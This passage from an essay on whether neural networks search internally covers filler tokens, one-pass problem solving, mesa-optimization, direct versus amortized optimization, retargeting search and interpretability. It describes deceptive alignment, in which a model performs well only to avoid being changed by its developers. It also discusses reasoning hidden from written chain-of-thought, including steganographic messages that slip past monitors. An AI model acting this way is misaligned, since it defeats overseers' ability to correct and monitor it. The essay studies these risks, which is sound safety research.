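But the experiment didn't isolate the comparison. With the instruction last, GPT-4-turbo did nearly as badly when it had to look up the digit for just one candidate, so it may have failed at the lookup and never had scores to compare. The prompts were also largely untuned, and both models are now far out of date. Later experiments have tested whether giving a model more positions to compute at makes up for not writing out its reasoning.

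### Filler tokens

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer to decide whether a list of short rows of digits contains three rows that add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 15, 42 and 53 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, and so do their second digits. A list of 12 rows contains 220 triples to check.

Some models had to answer immediately, while others first received a series of dots that carried no information about the problem. On problems with 12 rows of three digits, the models given dots got every answer right. The others got 66% right, which the researchers describe as nearly random.

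The dots help because the network computes at every token position, whatever the token is. In one layer, each dot's position can add a different pair of rows. In the next layer, each of these positions can check whether any third row completes the sum. The final position then detects whether any of them found a match. The number of dots needed grows with the square of the number of rows, but the number of layers stays the same.

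A filler token such as a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the lowest layer as a word of written reasoning can. Like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's work, filler therefore adds width but no depth and leaves a transformer within TC⁰. The looping that OpenAI reportedly uses in GPT-6 Astra does add depth.

Training a model to use the dots was difficult. Models trained only with dots did no better than models without them. The successful models were also trained on worked solutions that checked every pair independently. Pfau and colleagues then tried worked solutions in which each step depended on earlier results, so that a triple's second column mattered only if its first had passed. With these, the model didn't learn to use the dots in eight of nine training runs. The dots suit a procedure that checks everything at once, and worked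 solutions with dependent steps usually didn't teach the models such a procedure.

### Filler in large models

Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, did benefit, apparently without being trained to. The models had to answer mathematics problems immediately. Some were first given filler such as "1 2 3", and others were shown the same problem several times.

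On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. Results on generated arithmetic problems varied much more between models:

| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 100 | With the problem shown ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
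| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Opus 4.5 did about as well on the competition problems when the prompt left out the explanation of the filler or called the numbers distractors. This suggests that the improvement did not come merely from telling the model it had extra space.

Repeating a problem may help for the same reason that putting the instruction first helped GPT-4-turbo. On the second reading, the whole question is already in the earlier text, so the model can process each number with the goal available. This can't be the full explanation, because counting helped the Claude models about as much.

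The gains also depend on the task and the filler. Counting made Gemini 3 Pro much worse at arithmetic, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an earlier result in which 300 counting tokens raised the model's accuracy on three-step factual questions from 18% to 34%. This is surprising because each step needs the previous answer, and filler doesn't add depth. Perhaps the three steps already fitted into the model's layers, and the extra positions let it look up facts for several possible intermediate answers at once.

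Qwen3 235B gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a strong gain for a Qwen3 model of the same size on a counting task when the filler was a list of animals. Fibonacci numbers helped much less, which suggests that the model needed more than extra tokens. The useful information seemed to come from the filler as a whole rather than any single position, and the order of the tokens mattered, but these results don't show what the model computes while it processes the filler.

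### How long a problem fits into one answer?

Greenblatt also estimated how hard the problems are that models can solve without writing anything down. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each competition problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a selective high-school contest. When the model saw each problem five times and had to answer immediately, it solved about half of the problems it had estimated would take such a student three to four minutes.

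A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For models able to benefit, repeating the problem lengthened this horizon by about 1.3 times. Written reasoning helped much more. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of all the problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 51% when it saw the problem five times and answered immediately. The time estimates come from the model, not from timing students. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

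We also can't infer how many steps a network takes from how many minutes a person needs. One of the three-to-four-minute problems is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 105. A model could find this by building all the pairings and counting them, or by multiplying 7 × 5 × 3, because the first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the one after that has three. It could also have learned the answer from a similar problem. All three methods produce the same output, but only the first builds any candidates.

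If a model performs better with filler, that doesn't show which method it uses. Filler adds width, which can help the model score a list of options, expand paths without guidance, or do ordinary arithmetic. Greenblatt's results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, even on problems whose other parts are harder for people.

Researchers also cannot rely on the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

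## Which safety arguments depend on where the line is drawn?

Researchers often can't tell whether a model reached its answer by comparing options, by building them step by step, or by doing neither. The difference hardly matters for some safety arguments, but others hold only if the network can build new options while it runs.

| Argument | What it assumes about the network | Is one-shot scoring enough? |
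|---|---|---|
| A model may pursue the wrong objective | A score decides the choice, or even just a misleading rule | Yes |
| A model may find plans that nobody foresaw | It has options beyond the familiar ones | Only with great width |
| One pass is too short for long hidden planning | Such planning takes many dependent steps | The argument doesn't rule it out |
| Developers could give a model's search a new target | They can replace the scorer separately | Yes, but only among existing options |

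### Pursuing the wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for red things earns the same reward. If later mazes have blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, that agent will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

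One-shot scoring is enough for an agent to choose the option it rates highest. Suppose the agent sees a blue door, a red vase and a grey chair, and scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for redness. It picks the vase without generating any further options.

The same failure can happen without any scores. *Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, 2020) describes a lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads. It could learn three rules: use one setting of its two thrusters when red ground is to the left, the reverse setting when red ground is to the right, and equal thrust when red ground is directly below. If the pad were blue and a crater were red, the lander would steer into the crater without comparing options.

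Evan Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with an objective that changes with the situation. Hubinger also thought, though with uncertainty, that a model would need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that people can invent an objective for any agent after the fact, and that a tool designed to find the objective behind a search would fail on the lander. Under this argument, finding that a network doesn't search in the strict sense gives little reassurance that it is safe.

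Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model does well on the training objective only as a means to some other end. The model might have just two options, to behave as its developers want or to pursue its own goal, so one-shot scoring could choose between them. Scoring the options is the difficult part, because the scores have to reflect that misbehaving now could lead the developers to change the model. The model might compute this in several steps each time, or it might have learned it in training and apply it directly.

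### Finding plans that nobody foresaw

Hubinger and colleagues also warn that an unintended optimizer might take extreme actions, far outside what its developers had in mind. This argument depends on where the options come from. A one-shot scorer can only choose among the options it represents, so if those are all familiar, it will take a familiar action. But the developers may not know which options it represents, since a network could form unusual ones before scoring them all.

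Long plans are harder to cover with one-shot scoring. If a plan has 20 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10^20 complete plans, far too many to score in one round. A solver that expands only the best option at each level makes 200 evaluations, although it may miss the best plan. The worry about long, novel plans therefore depends on iterated expansion, usually guided by scores.

A large set of options is also risky because the highest-scoring option may be the one the network overrates most. If all the options are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of ten options is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the highest of 1,000 by 3.2, and the highest of a million by 4.9. Greater width therefore favours options that benefit from flaws in the score, though the effect grows slowly. Score-guided expansion can add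 to the problem by building further options from an overrated one.

### When training would favour search

Hubinger and colleagues devoted a large part of their paper to the conditions under which training might produce a mesa-optimizer. In one argument they measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. They suppose that a model faces N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy, and that training can apply P bits in total. Training can spend these bits on tuning the model's responses, but then each situation gets only 1/N of them. It can also build a search procedure into the model, at a cost of f(x), and the model can then apply x bits to whatever situation comes up. Training should favour the x that maximises

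(P − f(x))/N + x,

where f(x) can't exceed P. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Number of situations | Bits from the model's own search | Bits from tuning, per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With ten situations, tuning does nearly all the work. With 1,000, training should spend everything on search.

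The formula has no term for the number of steps, but the number of bits affects which kind of search could supply them. Picking one option from 32 gives five bits, which is easy with one-shot scoring. To get 50 bits in one round, a network would have to score about 10^15 options. It could get the same 50 bits from five rounds of 1,024 options, if each round narrowed down what the next had to cover. In this model, the more varied the situations are, the more strongly training favors iterated expansion.

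Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. One of its assumptions is that a search procedure takes about the same effort to build however varied the situations are, but an efficient search usually relies on knowledge of its subject.

Search can also be a compact way to store a policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general program for solving mazes. If training favours simple models, it might produce the program even from a single maze. Such a program has to extend paths but doesn't need scores to guide it.

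Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, because training would then favor rules of thumb worked out in advance. They expect memory to encourage search, because a model that can save intermediate results has longer to finish a computation. The penalty and memory both matter more for iterated expansion than for one-shot scoring, which takes few steps.

The speculative conjecture that the shallowest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer is more plausible for iterated expansion than for one-shot scoring, which already uses width to save depth.

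Training must also be able to reach the search procedure through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. This is probably a greater obstacle to score-guided expansion than to one-shot scoring, because the network has to score options, select among them and build new ones in successive layers before it performs any better. One-shot scoring could improve a little with each option added.

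Even if training could produce a search procedure, it may not be worth the computation it uses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that, with a fixed amount of computation, search uses time and memory that could have run a better policy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, might favour simple programs, but according to the post this preference is probably too weak to make up for the time and memory search uses. The argument doesn't apply to goal-directed behaviour that works without search, such as Barnett's lander.

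In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well without an external one. Leela's policy network has since reached a rating of nearly 2300 with a single pass per move, and experiments have found look-ahead along one or two lines but no tree. This is only a partial test, but stored knowledge and a little look-ahead may produce stronger play than they expected.

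Some tasks do require a program to build its options. Suppose two players start with a random string and take turns adding A or B. After every turn, a computer replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to predict without calculating it. The first bit of the code after ten turns decides the winner. The earlier codes carry no usable information about the result, so rules of thumb don't help. A player has to build the lines of play, of which there are 1,024, and scores help only by showing which lines can be skipped. In few practical tasks are rules of thumb this useless.

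### Direct and amortized optimization

A network can also reproduce the results of optimization without performing any. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of solving a problem. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem x by looking for the option y with the smallest loss:

answer = argmin of L(x, y) over all options y.

An amortized optimizer learns a function f from many problems and their solutions, and then applies it:

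answer = f(x).

Amortized optimization happens during training, which adjusts f until its answers are good on average. Training takes a lot of compute, but each later answer takes only one forward pass. An ordinary policy network is an example of amortized optimization, while Monte Carlo tree search is an example of direct optimization.

Millidge thinks direct and amortized optimizers raise different safety problems. With enough computation, a direct optimizer's behaviour can differ arbitrarily from anything it did before, so its safety depends on its objective. An amortized optimizer can only generalize from its training, so its behaviour should stay closer to what developers have already seen. Its safety therefore depends on its training data as well as its reward.

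The distinction between direct and amortized optimization differs from the one between one-shot and iterated search. Millidge says direct optimizers typically need a lot of iteration, but the formula for direct optimization doesn't require any. One-shot scoring is enough for direct optimization in an example from a comment on the post, where a language model writes many answers, a separate reward model scores them all, and a program keeps the best. The scores can also be amortized, as in the chess program that compares a network's predictions of Stockfish's estimates. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine direct and amortized optimization, and says people seem to do the same, acting out of habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and difficult.

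Commenters challenged the reassuring part of this account. One argued that the danger of mesa-optimization is that an amortized process might produce a model that optimizes directly, a possibility Millidge discusses only in a postscript. Another pointed out that if the training data includes unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find, the network will learn to reproduce them. A chess network that learns from Stockfish can play sacrifices that Stockfish found by searching. Similarly, a network that never searches could carry out an extreme plan if its training data included such plans found by search.

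### A pass too short to plan in

In the postscript, Millidge suggests that current networks would have difficulty running a powerful direct optimizer inside a single pass, because a pass has a fixed length and the network can't loop or follow branches as a tree search does. Millidge is uncertain, and thinks larger networks or new designs could change this. One commenter thought that nobody knows enough about what direct optimizers require, and that ordinary feed-forward networks can compute a surprisingly rich range of functions.

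A single forward pass is short, which is a reason to doubt that a network can run a long chain of guided steps before it writes anything. This is little reason to doubt that it can do one-shot scoring, which takes only a few layers. A shallow network could still compare several actions and select the one that serves the wrong objective, without writing out the comparison.

Even for iterated expansion, the reassurance depends on the task. It is weak for finding routes, because a network can join short paths into long ones in a few rounds. It is stronger when each step depends on the full history of the search, or when there are too many options to build in parallel.

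Developers can also lengthen the computation by looping the layers, which allows more rounds, or by feeding internal states back from one token to the next, which could remove the limit almost entirely. Hubinger and colleagues had already named recurrence in 2019 as a condition that favours mesa-optimizers.

The limit on a single pass doesn't apply to a search that continues from one token to the next. Millidge considers a model that hides information in the text it writes and reads that information in later passes. No single pass would have to be deep, and the reasoning would look readable even though it also contained a hidden message. Millidge thinks this kind of search would probably be hard to learn from ordinary next-token training. But if a model did learn it, a measure that treats every written token as a readable break would miss the search.

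Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. So models can do more useful work that doesn't appear in their written reasoning, though that work need not be search. Stored knowledge, arithmetic and one-shot scoring could all contribute.

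### Giving a search a new target

If a model contains a search procedure, developers might be able to choose what it searches for. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes finding the model's internal concept of what developers want, such as what the user intends, then finding the search procedure and making that concept its target.

Replacing the target of a model's search would close the gap between the objective developers trained the model on and the one it pursues, which Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem. Developers would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. The method also works only if the model has suitable concepts and its search has a target that developers can replace.

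Retargeting a search doesn't require it to proceed in steps, and steps can make retargeting harder. In the 27-line puzzle, a solver that scores all the complete lines has one scoring rule to replace, while a solver that expands only the best option at each level scores options in three rounds. Suppose the new target favours a line that starts with B, but the developers change only the scores in the last round. The solver still prefers A in the first round, so it never builds B's lines. A standard transformer would have a separate copy of the scoring rule in different layers for each round, and the developers would have to find all three. A looped network might use one copy for every round.

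One-shot scoring has the opposite weakness, because a new target can't add options to the set. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in the comments. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans, so it might consider ten or a million. Most of the work is then in coming up with those plans, and replacing the final score may not change which plans the model considers.

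Shah also argued that a search like A* is fast because its estimates suit a particular goal, so developers would have to replace the estimates too. Wentworth replied that a program can produce such estimates automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for instance, the shortest route to any destination is a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful estimate. Wentworth added that a general search can call itself on smaller problems, and that developers need to change only the target of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a network could work this way but still expected search to play a smaller role than knowledge of particular tasks.

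Another commenter used Stockfish to show that a search may still work properly after its target changes but perform much worse. If someone asked Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game instead of winning, the search would still run, but its rules for judging whether a position is winning would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied would be a difficult case. It uses the same signals to represent a route and to rate it, so developers couldn't easily replace the ratings without disturbing the routes. Bush and colleagues redirected a similar network, but they did so by writing part of a new plan into its internal state, not by changing its goal. Both networks arguably search, but researchers have not identified a separate goal in either one that developers could change.

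### Whether the label matters

In the interview about chess networks, Filan suggested that the various procedures people call search might raise different safety concerns, and that it would help to map them. Jenner agreed but said the chess study hadn't done much of this mapping. Its definition of look-ahead came mainly from what the researchers could show the network doing rather than from an analysis of possible dangers. Jenner also thought the study had probably done little to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, partly because planning in a language model might look very different.

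A more sweeping objection is that researchers should not look for search at all. A broad definition gives them little idea of what to look for, while a narrow one may miss the approximation of search that a network has learned. Even if they find a search, it may not reveal the model's overall goal. A network could compare some options for one reason and discard others for another, with no single goal behind both that researchers could read or replace.

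Search can also happen in a model's written output. A user can ask a language model to list ten options, rate them and choose the best, and a program can make it repeat the process thousands of times. If a model can do dangerous things this way, it matters little whether it also searches within a single forward pass. The difference matters more for monitoring, because people can read a written search but not one that takes place between layers.

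For someone deciding whether to release a model, knowing what it can do, and under what conditions, is therefore more useful than knowing whether its method counts as "search". But capability tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. To predict behaviour in other situations, developers need to know something about the mechanism, such as whether the model chooses between options by scoring them and whether it can build options it has never seen.

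### Checking large models for search

This kind of knowledge is hard to get. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, because complete accounts had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

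Even tiny networks can be hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters, but failed. By comparison, the Sokoban network of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters.

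*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger aim, arguing that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire found individual neurons easier to interpret than many researchers had assumed. Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of network, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. But it is unclear whether the same methods would work on leading companies' models, whose designs are not public.

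Researchers can show that a network meets the strict criterion by finding one good case in which changing only an option's score changes what the network builds next. Showing that a large model never does this is much harder, because the search might appear only on certain problems or in a part of the network that nobody has examined. Counting layers avoids this difficulty because the number of layers limits the number of dependent steps, whatever the network has learned. But this limit can't rule out a short search or a one-shot choice.
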